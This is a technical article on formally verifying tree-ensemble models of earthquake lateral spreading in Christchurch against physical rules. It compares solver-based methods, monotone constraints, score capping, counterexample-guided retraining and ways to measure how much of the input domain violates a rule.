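*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) points out that silva supports only perturbations with a separate limit on each feature. This limitation matters less for physical rules than for attackers. The premises of rules A, C and D are boxes, and rescaling the features turns a box into a cube around its centre. If silva proved that the label is constant in the cube, running the model at one point in it would identify the label. Rule B does not fit this approach, because it compares scores and allows both inputs to have the same label.

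Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's VoTE, developed from 2019 onward, follows the paths through the trees and collects the regions on which the output is constant. Later versions first calculate a range that must contain every possible output for a box of inputs. If the whole range satisfies the rule, the box needs no further work. Otherwise, they refine the range by dividing the box along the leaves of the next tree and repeating the calculation on each part. For the pair of trees, the first range runs from −1.5 to 0.5. Dividing the domain along the leaves of tree 1 reduces the range to the single value −0.5 in each of the four parts.

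VoTE can test any property of the relation between one input and its output, including the rule that a predicted displacement stays within physical limits. But the number of regions grows exponentially, and the tool scales poorly to data with many features, such as images. The 2021 review found that silva is generally faster than VoTE and can handle larger models.

Neither tool reports a bound on the score if the user stops it early. VoTE's ranges could in principle provide one, since the top of the range for each unfinished box is an upper bound on the score in that box.

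### Choosing a method for a rule

The methods differ as much in the rules they accept as in their speed:

| Method | After an early stop | Rules A, C and D | Rule B | Linear relations between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT | no information | yes | yes | yes |
| Pseudo-Boolean | no information | yes | yes | no |
| MILP | valid upper bound | yes | yes | yes, with added variables |
| Clique merging | valid upper bound | yes | not in published form | no |
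| Veritas | upper bound and usually a real input | yes | yes | with a custom test |
| silva | undecided | yes, after rescaling | no | no |
| VoTE | undecided | yes | not in published form | not in published form |

For a model with four features and 100 trees, such as Kumar's, Z3 is a sensible first choice because it needs no adaptation and its arithmetic is exact. If Z3 does not finish, Veritas or a MILP solver can at least bound how large a violation could be. Kumar expects models with more features to need techniques like these.

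The published times are only a rough guide to that choice. Most of them are for checking robustness or sensitivity, and the tests used different computers, time limits and models. Nobody has run all these methods on the same set of physical rules.

### Engineering uses before the Christchurch study

Kumar writes that "no study has applied formal verification to check domain-specific physical specifications" to tree ensembles, and that all earlier work focused on adversarial robustness or generic sensitivity. The second claim fits most of the literature. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) used robustness for its comparisons because the field had concentrated on it.

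Veritas, an earlier method, was designed for questions other than robustness, and Kumar credits it with such tasks in the literature review. Its preprint includes a section on domain-specific questions about football, using a model with 126 trees of depth 10 that predicts the chance of a goal within the next ten actions. Devos and colleagues asked when a backward pass raises that chance, and Veritas returned a cut-back, a pass from near the goal line back towards a teammate. They had already used an SMT solver in 2020 to prove a rule about midfield passes and to check monotonicity.

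A football rule is specific to its domain, but it isn't a physical rule. VoTE came closer to an engineering setting, with a case study on a classifier that predicts whether two moving vehicles will collide. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested that classifier's robustness to input noise, which requires no knowledge of how vehicles move. They found the method practical for up to 25 trees of depth 20 on data with few features. Kumar also cites Sato and colleagues, who extract the ranges of inputs where a model violates a property so that a filter can block those inputs.

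Other applications also preceded Kumar's study. Carnegie Mellon's Tree Ensemble Accreditor (2022) dealt with radiation-safety models, and in 2024 researchers used Veritas to check policies (models that choose actions) for robots and for logistics at Airbus. Kumar's paper also makes a narrower claim, to be the first use of SMT-based verification on geotechnical models, which is safer because none of these examples contradicts it.

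## Results on earthquake lateral spreading, and attempts to repair the models

None of the five models that Kumar verified satisfies all four rules. He trained them on 5,832 of the 7,291 Christchurch sites and measured their accuracy on the other 1,459. Always predicting no spreading would be right for about 58% of the sites, so an accuracy in the high sixties is only a modest improvement.

### Five models against four rules

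Two of the models are XGBoost ensembles and three are EBMs. The monotone XGBoost model has constraints on groundwater depth, distance and PGA, but not on slope. One EBM has a constraint on PGA alone, and the fully constrained EBM has one on each of the four features.

| Model | A: deep groundwater | B: rising PGA | C: far away, weak shaking | D: as C, flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
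| XGBoost, unconstrained | broken | broken | broken | broken | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, monotone | broken | proved | broken | broken | 69.3% |
| EBM, unconstrained | broken | broken | broken | broken | 80.1% |
| EBM, PGA monotone | broken | proved | broken | broken | 70.5% |
| EBM, fully constrained | broken | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

Each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the difference between 69.3% and 70.5% is too small to be meaningful. Kumar also ran ten-fold cross-validation, which trains the model ten times and holds out a different tenth of the data each time. Accuracy was 83.2% for the unconstrained XGBoost model and 67.4% for the monotone one. By that measure, the constraints reduced accuracy by almost 16 points instead of 13.

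Every model breaks rule A. The solver returned these sites, all with groundwater slightly deeper than 5 m:

| Model | Groundwater depth | Distance to free face | Score | Probability of spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 5.001 m | 1.35 km | 0.065 | 52% |
| XGBoost, monotone | 5.014 m | 11 m | 0.221 | 56% |
| EBM, unconstrained | 5.000 m | 5 m | 1.68 | 84% |
| EBM, PGA monotone | 5.00 m | 5 m | 0.14 | 53% |
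| EBM, fully constrained | 5.003 m | 3 m | 0.012 | 50.3% |

The last four sites are practically on a river bank, and the free face's contribution outweighs that of the deep groundwater. The monotone XGBoost model's counterexample has a PGA of 0.33 g, the lowest in the domain. Since that model satisfies rule B, it predicts spreading at this site at any level of shaking in the domain.

The violations of rules C and D have low scores too. Unconstrained XGBoost gives a 54% probability of lateral spreading at a site 2.501 km from a free face on almost flat ground. The unconstrained EBM gives 51% at 2.72 km on a slope of 0.001%.

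The solver need not return the worst violation, so a score of 0.012 does not establish Kumar's claim that the fully constrained EBM breaks rule A by a thin margin. This counterexample has a slope of only 2.5% and a PGA of 0.46 g. If the constraints hold for the whole score, the worst case is the site with the steepest slope and strongest shaking that rule A covers, and its score could be far above 0.012. Running the model once at that site would then give the true margin.

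### The verify-fix-verify loop

Kumar proposes a loop for repairing a model. An engineer trains it for accuracy, verifies the rules, uses the counterexamples to choose a fix, applies the fix and verifies again. The XGBoost model initially broke all four rules. Kumar retrained it with monotone constraints and then proved rule B, but the model still broke the other three. He went through the loop twice for the EBM, first constraining PGA and then all four features.

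Retraining produces new trees, so earlier proofs no longer apply and every rule must be checked again. Without this check, an engineer might assume that monotone constraints had made the model satisfy every rule. But repeated checking and retraining does not identify which fix will work, and it may never produce a compliant model; Kumar's EBM still violated rule A after the second round.

A monotone constraint controls only the direction of an effect, so it cannot enforce a threshold rule. For example, the toy ensemble meets the constraints on all four features but still breaks rule A. Adding 10 to its base score would make it predict spreading everywhere without violating any constraint.

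Constraints can still make a threshold rule easier to satisfy. In the fully constrained EBM, long distance and weak shaking can only lower the score, which probably explains why rules C and D hold there. The constraints alone did not guarantee that these rules would hold, so the solver had to prove them.

### Accuracy and compliance in 33 variants

Kumar trained 33 variants to see whether other settings would give a better compromise. The 24 XGBoost variants combine four tree depths (3, 5, 7 and 9) with 20, 50 or 100 trees, each with and without constraints. The nine EBMs differ in their constraints and in how many pairwise interactions they may use.

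He measured compliance only for rule B, and only on samples. In each of 120 sweeps, he held groundwater depth, distance and slope fixed, raised PGA through its range and checked whether the prediction ever fell.

| Model family | Variants | Test accuracy | Sweeps that obey rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 12 | 74.0–84.2% | 0% |
| XGBoost, monotone | 12 | 68.3–70.0% | 100% |
| EBM, unconstrained | 4 | 74.6–80.1% | 3.3% |
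| EBM, PGA monotone | 4 | 67.9–70.5% | 100% |
| EBM, fully constrained | 1 | 67.2% | 100% |

Passing 120 sweeps does not prove that a model follows the rules, although a correctly implemented constraint should ensure that the constrained models pass. Kumar concludes that no variant is both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant with the rules. This is true of the variants he trained, because every one above 80% is unconstrained and breaks rule B, but another method could still achieve a better compromise.

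Kumar also states that a gap of 10 to 15 points persists for every model family and setting, but the ranges he reports are inconsistent with this. The least accurate unconstrained XGBoost variant scored 74.0% and no constrained one scored below 68.3%, so constraining that variant lowered its accuracy by at most 5.7 points. The same comparison for EBMs gives a drop of at most 6.7 points.

Accuracy varies with model size by ten points for unconstrained XGBoost but by less than two for monotone XGBoost. The more accurate unconstrained models therefore seem to get most of their advantage from patterns that the constraints forbid.

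### Why the constraints cost so much here

Monotone constraints often reduce predictive performance much less. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained models on five public datasets about loan defaults and bankruptcies, using XGBoost and two similar libraries. He measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The constraints lowered AUC by 0.6% to 0.9% on average, depending on the library, and by 2.9% in the worst case.

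A relative loss of AUC is not the same as a loss of percentage points in accuracy. The nearest Christchurch figure for relative loss of AUC comes from the 2026 EBM of Hsiao and colleagues. They edited the model by hand to remove unphysical effects, and its AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80, a relative loss of 9%.

Koklev found something similar when he deliberately reversed the constraints, for example by forcing predicted risk to rise with income. The reversed constraints lowered XGBoost's AUC by 8.6% on average and by 21.2% on one dataset. In Christchurch, the constraint on PGA agrees with physics but conflicts with part of the data, because most of the strongly shaken sites did not spread. Koklev chose his constraints from economic reasoning, checked them against the training data and left features with mixed evidence unconstrained, so he might well have left PGA unconstrained in Christchurch.

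Koklev suggests that if a constraint worsens predictions as much as a reversed constraint would, that may be a reason to reconsider it. For lateral spreading, it is a better reason to look for missing features. If soil type explains why the strongly shaken sites stayed in place, a model that includes soil type could obey rule B and still predict those sites correctly.

Dataset size and the share of features constrained may also contribute, but they cannot be the main reason, since constraining PGA alone lowered the EBM's performance by 9.6 points. Koklev found performance losses below about 0.2% on his two largest datasets and the highest losses on one with 7,352 training records and constraints on 41 of its 64 features. Kumar had fewer records and constrained three or four of his four features.

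The test may also exaggerate how much the constraints worsen predictions. Shaking varies gradually across a city, so a narrow range of PGA corresponds to particular neighbourhoods. An unconstrained model can use PGA to identify neighbourhoods that did not spread, which improves its score when the test sites come from the same neighbourhoods. This advantage would disappear in another city. One of Koklev's datasets allows a test under changed conditions, with training on loans from 2007 to 2015 and testing on loans from 2017 and 2018. The constraints reduced AUC by about 0.1% there. The Christchurch data cover only one earthquake, so they do not allow such a test.

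Models with physical constraints can still be highly accurate. Ramani and colleagues claim state-of-the-art accuracy for their solubility models, although their model for multiple solvents has constraints on only three of its 380 input features.

### Editing the learned curves

Hsiao and colleagues repaired their EBM without retraining it. For groundwater depth and PGA, they discarded the parts of each curve that contradicted physics and fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to the rest. For distance to the free face, they used a step function, because a free face promotes spreading nearby and has little effect beyond a certain distance. To correct three tables of pairwise interactions, they built a physically plausible version of each from the edited curves, then replaced the original entries that differed from it by more than 40% of the table's range. This changed about 12% of the 900 entries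 in the table for groundwater depth and PGA.

Accuracy fell by about 5 points in the published figures, from 79.9% to 75.0%, although Kumar puts the loss at about 10. False alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of test sites, while missed cases fell slightly, from 13.2% to 12.8%. This may be acceptable for a screening tool, since a false alarm leads to an unnecessary site investigation, while a missed case can lead to a damaged building.

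One of the new false alarms is the site 0.09 km from the river that did not spread at 0.52 g. The original model classified it correctly, but for a physically wrong reason. The interaction of distance and PGA contributed −3.7 to the site's score, as if strong shaking beside a river made spreading less likely. In the edited model, that interaction contributes +3.2.

The edit reduced accuracy less than Kumar's constraints did, but it may also have achieved less. Hsiao and colleagues' model has a fifth feature, elevation, which helps separate high ground from low. They also left the interaction between elevation and PGA unchanged, although it was the most influential term in the original model. The edited score could therefore still fall as PGA rises at some elevations. Hsiao and colleagues checked SHAP values at the training sites, where the contribution of PGA rose as expected, but that does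 not prove rule B for the whole domain. The exact test for EBMs, which compares neighbouring PGA bins, would determine whether the rule holds throughout.

### Capping the score

Rules A, C and D only limit how high the score may be in a known region. An engineer can therefore enforce them after training by capping the score at zero there:

$$f_{\text{cap}}(\mathbf{x})=\begin{cases}\min(f(\mathbf{x}),\,0) & \text{if } g>5 \text{ or } (\ell>2.5 \land p<0.35)\\ f(\mathbf{x}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

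The capped model satisfies the three rules by construction, without a solver. Rule D needs no cap of its own because rule C implies it.

If the original model satisfies rule B, so does the capped one. Suppose PGA rises from $p$ to $p'$ at one site, and call the two inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$. If the cap applies to both inputs or to neither, it cannot reverse the order of their scores. The only other possibility is that the site leaves the capped region as PGA passes 0.35 g. In that case,

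$$f_{\text{cap}}(\mathbf{x})\le f(\mathbf{x})\le f(\mathbf{x}')=f_{\text{cap}}(\mathbf{x}').$$

The proof depends on rule C applying to weak shaking. A cap that applied only to strong shaking could make the score drop as PGA rises.

Capping the PGA-monotone EBM would therefore produce a model that satisfies all four rules, probably with an accuracy close to its original 70.5%. The fully constrained EBM is less accurate, at 67.2%, and still breaks rule A. The cap for rule C can hardly reduce accuracy on the Christchurch data, because only four training sites lie in its region and none of them spread. The cap for rule A would introduce errors only at sites that spread despite having groundwater deeper than 5 m. Kumar does not report the number of such sites, but there should be few if the rule is sound.

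Applying the same cap to the unconstrained XGBoost model would satisfy rules A, C and D with about 82.5% accuracy, leaving only rule B broken. Most of the trade-off Kumar reports is therefore between accuracy and rule B, rather than physical rules in general. His EBM results support this, since the constraint on PGA accounts for 9.6 of the 12.9 points lost, though that share might have been different if he had added the constraints in another order.

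Kumar names output capping as a promising extension but does not test it. One objection is that a cap would make the predicted probability jump at a groundwater depth of 5 m, where nothing physical changes. The unconstrained EBM gives a probability of 84% to a site beside a free face with groundwater just over 5 m deep. The cap would lower this to 50%, but the probability could still be 84% if the groundwater were slightly shallower.

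More seriously, the cap hides a fault without removing it. The counterexample showed that the EBM lets a nearby free face outweigh deep groundwater. The capped model still does this at 4.9 m, but it now passes a check of rule A. An engineer who uses a cap should therefore verify the uncapped model first and record its counterexamples.

Lowering the intercept instead would avoid the jump. Subtracting a constant from every score preserves rule B and cannot break C or D, and a large enough constant also enforces rule A. For the fully constrained EBM, the constant needed is the model's score at the extreme site described earlier. If that score is close to 0.012, the change would affect almost no predictions and the model would satisfy all four rules. If the score is much higher, the model would start to miss real cases of spreading elsewhere.

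### Retraining with counterexamples

A solver's counterexamples can also guide the training itself. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, developed such a method for models that detect spam and malicious websites:

1. XGBoost adds one tree to the model.
2. An integer-programming solver searches for an input, or a pair of inputs, that breaks one of the rules.
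3. The method turns the counterexample into a constraint on the leaf weights that produced it.
4. It retrains the model for accuracy, subject to all the constraints collected so far, and returns to step 2.
5. When the solver finds no more counterexamples, XGBoost adds the next tree.

The toy ensemble's violation of rule A shows how step 3 works. The counterexample, a site with groundwater at 5.5 m, a free face at 0.5 km and a PGA of 0.45 g, reaches leaves with weights 0.05 and 0.2. Step 3 adds the constraint that these weights sum to at most zero. The smallest change by sum of squares subtracts 0.125 from each, giving −0.075 and 0.075. No site with deep groundwater then scores above zero, so the ensemble satisfies rule A after one correction. Because shallow-groundwater sites near a free face share a leaf with the counterexample, the correction also lowers their scores from 0.50 and 0.70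 to 0.375 and 0.575, which a cap would leave unchanged.

The method accepts any rule of the form "if the inputs meet this condition, the scores lie in this set", provided the set is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its members. The scores that are at most zero form a convex set, as do the pairs in which the second score is at least as high as the first. All four of Kumar's rules therefore qualify, but Chen and colleagues did not test any rule that caps the score in a fixed region.

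Their experiments used monotonicity and several limits on how much a prediction may change when an attacker alters some features. On Twitter data, a model that satisfied five properties at once detected 81.6% of spam accounts, compared with 87.0% for ordinary XGBoost. The false-positive rate rose from 2.3% to 2.4%. For monotonicity alone, XGBoost's built-in constraint was more accurate than the new method (91.9% against 89.8%).

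Training is slow. The median time was 25 minutes on the smallest dataset and three days on the largest, while ordinary XGBoost took one minute. These models had only 4 to 10 trees, so the method might be impractical for an ensemble of 100. It can also fail to produce a model, because the constraints can become impossible to satisfy together, but any model it does return satisfies every rule.

Kumar suggests the looser approach of adding the counterexamples to the training data. For rule A, the engineer could label each counterexample as a site that did not spread. This does not force the model to obey the rule, since one added record among 5,832 may have little effect. For rule B, even the label is unclear, because a counterexample is a pair of inputs with inconsistent scores and either score could be wrong.

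### SHAP values and solver-computed explanations

Kumar also asked whether SHAP would have revealed a violation of rule A. He examined a site with groundwater at 5.65 m, for which unconstrained XGBoost gives a 91% probability of spreading (a score of 2.31). SHAP divides the score as follows:

| Feature | Value | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to free face | 1.21 km | 1.67 |
| PGA | 0.51 g | 0.61 |
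| Slope | 4.86% | 0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

These shares add up to 2.68, and adding the starting value of about −0.37 gives 2.31. Groundwater depth, the feature that makes this prediction a violation, ranks last of the four. Kumar argues that an engineer would read the chart as showing a site close to a free face, with strong shaking and a steep slope, and would find the prediction reasonable.

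SHAP's ranking might not mislead an attentive engineer. A distance of 1.21 km is about three times the farthest spreading that the Natural Hazards Commission reports for the Canterbury earthquakes, so a large positive share for distance is suspicious. SHAP also correctly shows that deep groundwater barely lowers the score. The ranking is misleading only if the engineer ignores the features at the bottom. SHAP's main limitation is that it explains only inputs someone has already chosen, so it cannot search the domain for a violation.

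A solver can produce explanations of its own. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are. For a site $\mathbf{x}$ that the model predicts will spread, a set $S$ is a sufficient reason if

$$\forall\mathbf{z}\in\mathcal{X}:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{j\in S} z_j=x_j\Big)\Rightarrow f(\mathbf{z})>0.$$

To find one, the program starts with all the features fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each feature, it uses the solver to check whether any input with the remaining fixed values has a score of zero or less. If the solver returns unsat, the feature is unnecessary and stays free. If it returns sat, the program fixes the feature again.

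The result can depend on the order in which the program frees features. Suppose the toy ensemble receives a site with groundwater at 1 m, a free face at 0.5 km and a PGA of 0.45 g. If the program frees distance first, it keeps only groundwater depth and PGA, because shallow groundwater and strong shaking give a positive score at any distance. If it frees groundwater depth first, it keeps only distance, because every site within 1 km of a free face has a positive score. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls both results subset-minimal, since neither contains an unnecessary feature, but only the second is the smallest possible. Four features have only 16 subsets, so a program can check them all.

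Such an explanation can show why a model breaks a rule. For the toy ensemble's counterexample to rule A, the only subset-minimal sufficient reason is distance. This proves that the ensemble predicts spreading near a free face at any groundwater depth, which no SHAP ranking can prove. Kumar defines sufficient reasons and proposes comparing them with SHAP's most important features, but reports no results.

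Sufficient reasons can also be too large to be useful. The guarantee covers every value of the free features, including combinations that never occur, so a single cell with a different prediction can force the program to keep another feature. Bassan and colleagues describe this as a common criticism and analyse a more lenient version, in which the prediction only has to stay the same with a chosen probability, such as 95%. That version tends to give shorter explanations, but it allows the prediction to change in some cases.

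## Counterexamples far from real data, and how much of the domain fails

Feature combinations that never occur also complicate the search for counterexamples, because a solver can return a site that doesn't exist. In Christchurch the most strongly shaken ground was high and far from the river, so a counterexample with a PGA of 0.57 g at the water's edge may match no site in the city. Kumar's fully constrained EBM breaks rule A at a site with groundwater 5.003 m deep only 3 m from a free face. Groundwater beside a river usually stands near river level, so this site would need a bank about 5 m high. If the area has no such banks, an engineer may reasonably ask why the violation matters. A single counterexample also doesn't show whether the model fails at one odd site or at thousands of ordinary ones.

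### Rare sites and impossible sites

The usual reply is that a physical rule is most useful where data are sparse, because held-out sites hardly test the model there. Kumar goes further and says reliable predictions matter most in sparsely sampled regions. That is true only if someone will use the model in those regions, which is likely if engineers apply a model trained on a single earthquake to another city.

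Kumar also separates two kinds of failure. In the first, no training site lies near the counterexample, so the model has no nearby data to learn from. In the second, the model predicts spreading even though there are training sites nearby and none of them spread. He places the violations of rule D in the second group. Only one training site meets that rule's premise, so the evidence is limited, but that site contradicts the model.

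This reply works for rare sites but not for impossible ones, where a wrong prediction can do no harm. Neither kind appears in the training data, so someone has to use other information to tell them apart.

### Constraints between features

An engineer who knows that a combination is impossible can exclude it from the domain. Suppose that river banks in an area are at most 3 m high, that groundwater lies near river level, and that the ground rises away from the river by at most 2%, or 20 m per kilometre. Groundwater depth then satisfies

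$$g\le 3+20\,\ell.$$

With this constraint in the query, the premise of rule A ($g>5$) can hold only at distances of more than 0.1 km. The counterexamples Kumar reports for the monotone XGBoost model and all three EBMs are 3 to 11 m from a free face, so the constraint excludes them. The unconstrained XGBoost model's counterexample, at 1.35 km, remains. The other four models would need a new query, since they may also break the rule farther from the river.

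The constraint is linear, so the query stays in QF_LRA. A wrong constraint can hide real violations. Testing it on the training sites is an easy safeguard, because if even one site breaks it, either the constraint or that site's record is wrong.

### Searching near the data

Varshney and colleagues use the training data instead of expert knowledge. They developed two methods for sensitivity queries, in which two inputs differ only in chosen features, but both methods also work for rules about a single input.

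The first method looks for the most typical counterexample:

1. For each feature, the thresholds in the trees divide its range into intervals. Count the share of training records in each interval.
2. Multiply the shares of the intervals that contain the input's feature values. For a pair of inputs, multiply the two products.
3. Have a MILP solver find the counterexample with the largest product. The solver can only maximise sums, so the program replaces the product with the sum of the logarithms.

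These shares are marginal distributions, which describe each feature separately. Multiplying them assumes that the features are independent. Suppose 20% of sites lie near a river and 20% had strong shaking, but no site had both. Multiplying the shares gives 4% for sites with both, although the true share is zero.

The second method can detect such gaps. It searches for empty boxes, which are bounded by thresholds on a few features and contain no training record:

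1. Z3 looks for an empty box defined by one feature, and prefers large boxes.
2. The program adds a clause that keeps the counterexample search out of the box. If no site has a PGA above 0.5 g within 0.2 km of a river, for example, the clause is $p\le 0.5\lor\ell\ge 0.2$.
3. It repeats the search, moving on to boxes defined by two and then three features, up to a limit of 1,500 clauses.

Varshney and colleagues measured the distance from each counterexample's cell to the nearest training record, leaving out the features that the query allows to change. The last column below gives the share of cases in which each method found a counterexample closer to the data than an ordinary search did.

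| Search | Mean distance to the data | Closer than ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | – |
| Empty boxes excluded | 0.31 | 81% |
| Largest product | 0.26 | 77% |
| Both | 0.17 | 86–87% |

The combined method's counterexamples were farther from the data in about 12% of cases, but by only 0.06 on average. When they were closer, the average difference was 0.47.

In a model of incomes, the ordinary search for a case where age flips the prediction returned a person who had never worked, yet had an occupation in transport and worked 92 hours a week. The nearest record was 0.66 away. The combined method reduced this distance to 0.02 by finding a 46-year-old manager who works 40 hours a week and whose prediction changes at age 33. But this person is female with the relationship status "husband", and she has a doctorate with an education level of 13.5, although a bachelor's degree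 is already level 13 in the data. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee a possible person, and two simple constraints between features would have excluded this one.

Counterexamples can also reproduce faults in the data. For a diabetes model, the combined method returned a patient whose skinfold thickness and insulin level were both zero. The nearest real record has the same zeros, which almost certainly stand for missing measurements.

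### What a restricted proof covers

The two methods differ in what an unsat answer proves. Maximising a product only changes which counterexample the solver returns, so an unsat answer still proves that the rule holds in the whole domain. An interval without training records has a share of zero, which has no logarithm. The program has to give such an interval a small positive share, because leaving it out would restrict the search, and an unsat answer would no longer cover the whole domain.

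If learned clauses or constraints between features are added, an unsat answer proves the rule only for inputs that satisfy all of them, so anyone who reports the proof should report those conditions too. Excluding empty boxes is therefore a poor fit for rules C and D. Only four training sites meet the premise of rule C, so the excluded boxes could cover most of the region the rule was written for.

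It is therefore best to run the unrestricted query first. If it returns unsat, no restriction is needed. If it returns sat, a second query with the restrictions shows whether the model also fails at realistic sites. If that query returns unsat, all violations lie in the excluded region, and the software that runs the model can warn users whose site falls there.

### Boxes that contain every violation

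A solver can also map where a model fails. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*, enclose all violations in boxes:

1. Find a counterexample with an SMT solver and treat it as a box of size zero.
2. Pick a feature and a direction, and examine a thin slab next to the box, one hundredth of the feature's range thick. If the solver finds a violation in the slab, extend the box to include it.
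3. Repeat for every feature in both directions until the box stops growing.
4. Exclude the box from the domain and search for another counterexample. Stop when the answer is unsat.

The solver's last answer proves that the rule holds everywhere outside the boxes. Many inputs inside the boxes may also obey the rule, because a single violation adds a whole slab. To exclude some of these inputs, the method cuts large boxes along slabs where it found no violation and discards any outer piece that the solver proves contains none.

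Sato and colleagues tested the method on an XGBoost model of house prices with 100 trees of depth 3 and seven features. The model violated a rule that houses with at least 7,000 square feet of living area must be priced at $500,000 or more. Enclosing the violations took 822 solver calls and 18 minutes, and cutting the box reduced its volume by 26%. The solver proved another rule, that no price reaches $10 million, with one call in under a second.

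Run time grows quickly with model size. The $500,000 rule took 15 hours with 250 trees of depth 3, and about 70 hours with 100 trees of depth 5. Sato and colleagues consider the method practical for fewer than about 200 trees of depth below 5. Thicker slabs save time but produce looser boxes. For a rule that every price exceeds $50,000, coarser settings cut the time by a third and increased the enclosed volume by a quarter.

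Sato and colleagues propose using the boxes as an input filter that rejects any input inside a box or sends it to separate software. For rules A, C and D, it is simpler and more precise to run the model and flag every site that meets the premise and has a positive score, which catches all violations and no compliant inputs. They prefer a filter because it acts before the model runs, but this saves almost no time when a program can evaluate millions of inputs per second, as Kumar's did. The boxes are more useful for diagnosis, since they show an engineer which kinds of site are affected.

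### Counting violating cells

XCount, a tool by Naik and colleagues, counts violations instead of enclosing them. It counts the cells from which a limited change in chosen features moves the score by more than a set threshold. In their example, two features with two split points each divide the input space into nine cells. Two neighbouring cells have scores of −15 and 70. With a threshold of 80, only these two cells are sensitive, so the count is 2 out of 9.

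XCount represents scores with algebraic decision diagrams. Such a diagram resembles a decision tree whose questions are yes/no variables, here one per threshold, but identical branches merge into one, which can save a great deal of memory. The direct way to count has four steps:

1. Convert each tree to a diagram and add the diagrams, which gives the score of every cell.
2. Make a second copy with separate variables for the chosen features, and subtract one copy from the other.
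3. Replace each difference with 1 if it is large enough and 0 otherwise, and exclude pairs that are too far apart.
4. Count the cells that belong to at least one remaining pair.

The sum in step 1 soon becomes too large for memory. XCount therefore fixes the chosen features at one pair of settings at a time, which makes many branches unreachable and keeps each diagram small. It also subtracts one copy of each tree from the other before adding the results.

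A cell can appear in several of these subproblems, so adding up the counts would count some cells more than once. XCount avoids this by keeping a random sample, without duplicates, of the cells found so far. If the sample grows too large, XCount halves the sampling rate and discards about half of the sample. The estimate is the final sample size divided by the final sampling rate. With the settings used in the experiments, the estimate has at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count.

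The benchmark contained 3,194 queries on models with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per query. Naik and colleagues compared XCount with two model counters, programs that count the solutions of a logical formula:

| Method | Type of count | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| XCount | approximate | 1,552 |
| Ganak | exact | 721 |
| ApproxMC | approximate | 579 |
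| One large diagram | exact | 153 |

XCount solved more than twice as many queries as the next best method but failed on over half. Its success rate fell below 50% for models with more than 400 thresholds. Where exact counts were available, 99% of its estimates were within 10% of them. Every query allowed only one threshold variable to change, so the counts covered jumps between neighbouring intervals but not slower changes across several thresholds.

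XCount ignores whether the score rises or falls, so it would need a small change to work for rule B. Kumar's main model may also have too many thresholds (up to 2,280) for XCount. But that model has only four features, so a program could evaluate all of its cells in a few hours and add up the violating ones exactly.

### Share of cells, volume or sites

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. Such a limit needs a definition, because "1% of the input space" can mean very different things. The toy ensemble breaks rule A wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 m and a free face is nearer than 1 km. Suppose engineers will use it on 1,000 sites, of which 100 have groundwater that deep, and 4 of those are within 1 km of a free face. The extent of the failure is then:

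| Measure | Within the premise of rule A | In the whole domain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cells | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Share of volume | 30% | 5.6% |
| Share of sites | 4 of 100 (4%) | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) |

The share of cells that break the rule depends on where the trees split. Suppose we add a tree that splits on distance at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 km, with leaf weights too small to change any prediction. Now 10 of the 12 cells within the premise break the rule, or 83%. Comparing two models by this measure makes sense only if both use the same grid. Naik and colleagues tested whether stronger regularisation, a penalty on complexity during training, makes models less sensitive. They combined the thresholds of all the models into one grid and found that the count fell as the penalty rose.

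Volume does not depend on the splits, but it does depend on the scale of each feature. If distance is measured on a logarithmic scale from 1 m to 3.29 km, the part below 1 km makes up 85% of the range instead of 30%. Volume also gives impossible sites the same weight as common ones.

Only the share of sites measures how often users will encounter the fault. Neither a solver nor a cell count can provide that share without information about the sites, but an engineer can estimate it by running the model on a representative sample. The estimate applies only to the use of the model that the sample represents. If a city used the toy ensemble only to screen land within 1 km of a river, every site with groundwater deeper than 5 m would get a wrong prediction under rule A, instead of 4 in 100.

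## When a proof is worth more than a test

Testing a model on sampled inputs is simple, works for any kind of model and can estimate how often a rule fails. A proof takes more preparation and addresses a narrower question. Kumar argues for the solver with a comparison in which it found a violation that 1.6 billion test points had missed. That comparison is weaker than it looks, but a proof can show that a rule holds for every input it covers, which ordinary sampling cannot do.

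### A violation between two grid points

Kumar tested the unconstrained XGBoost ensemble against rule C, which forbids predictions of spreading beyond 2.5 km when PGA is below 0.35 g. He found no violation using five evenly spaced grids, the largest of which took 184 s to check. Z3 found one in 0.19 s. According to Kumar, the model breaks the rule only in a thin strip, at distances of 2.500 to 2.505 km and slopes below 0.05%.

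The last two columns below are arithmetic from the size of each grid, not results that Kumar reports.

| Points per feature | Points in total | Points that meet the premise | Time | Spacing in distance | First distance beyond 2.5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 810,000 | 18,900 | under 0.1 s | 113 m | 2.609 km |
| 50 | 6,250,000 | 150,000 | 0.1 s | 67 m | 2.551 km |
| 100 | 100,000,000 | 2,160,000 | 1.7 s | 33 m | 2.526 km |
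| 150 | 506,250,000 | 10,530,000 | 17 s | 22 m | 2.517 km |
| 200 | 1,600,000,000 | 32,640,000 | 184 s | 17 m | 2.513 km |

The strip is 5 m wide, and no grid has a point inside it. The largest grid has consecutive points at 2.496 km, where the rule does not apply, and 2.513 km. Only 2% of its points meet the rule's premise, so the other 98% could not have revealed a violation.

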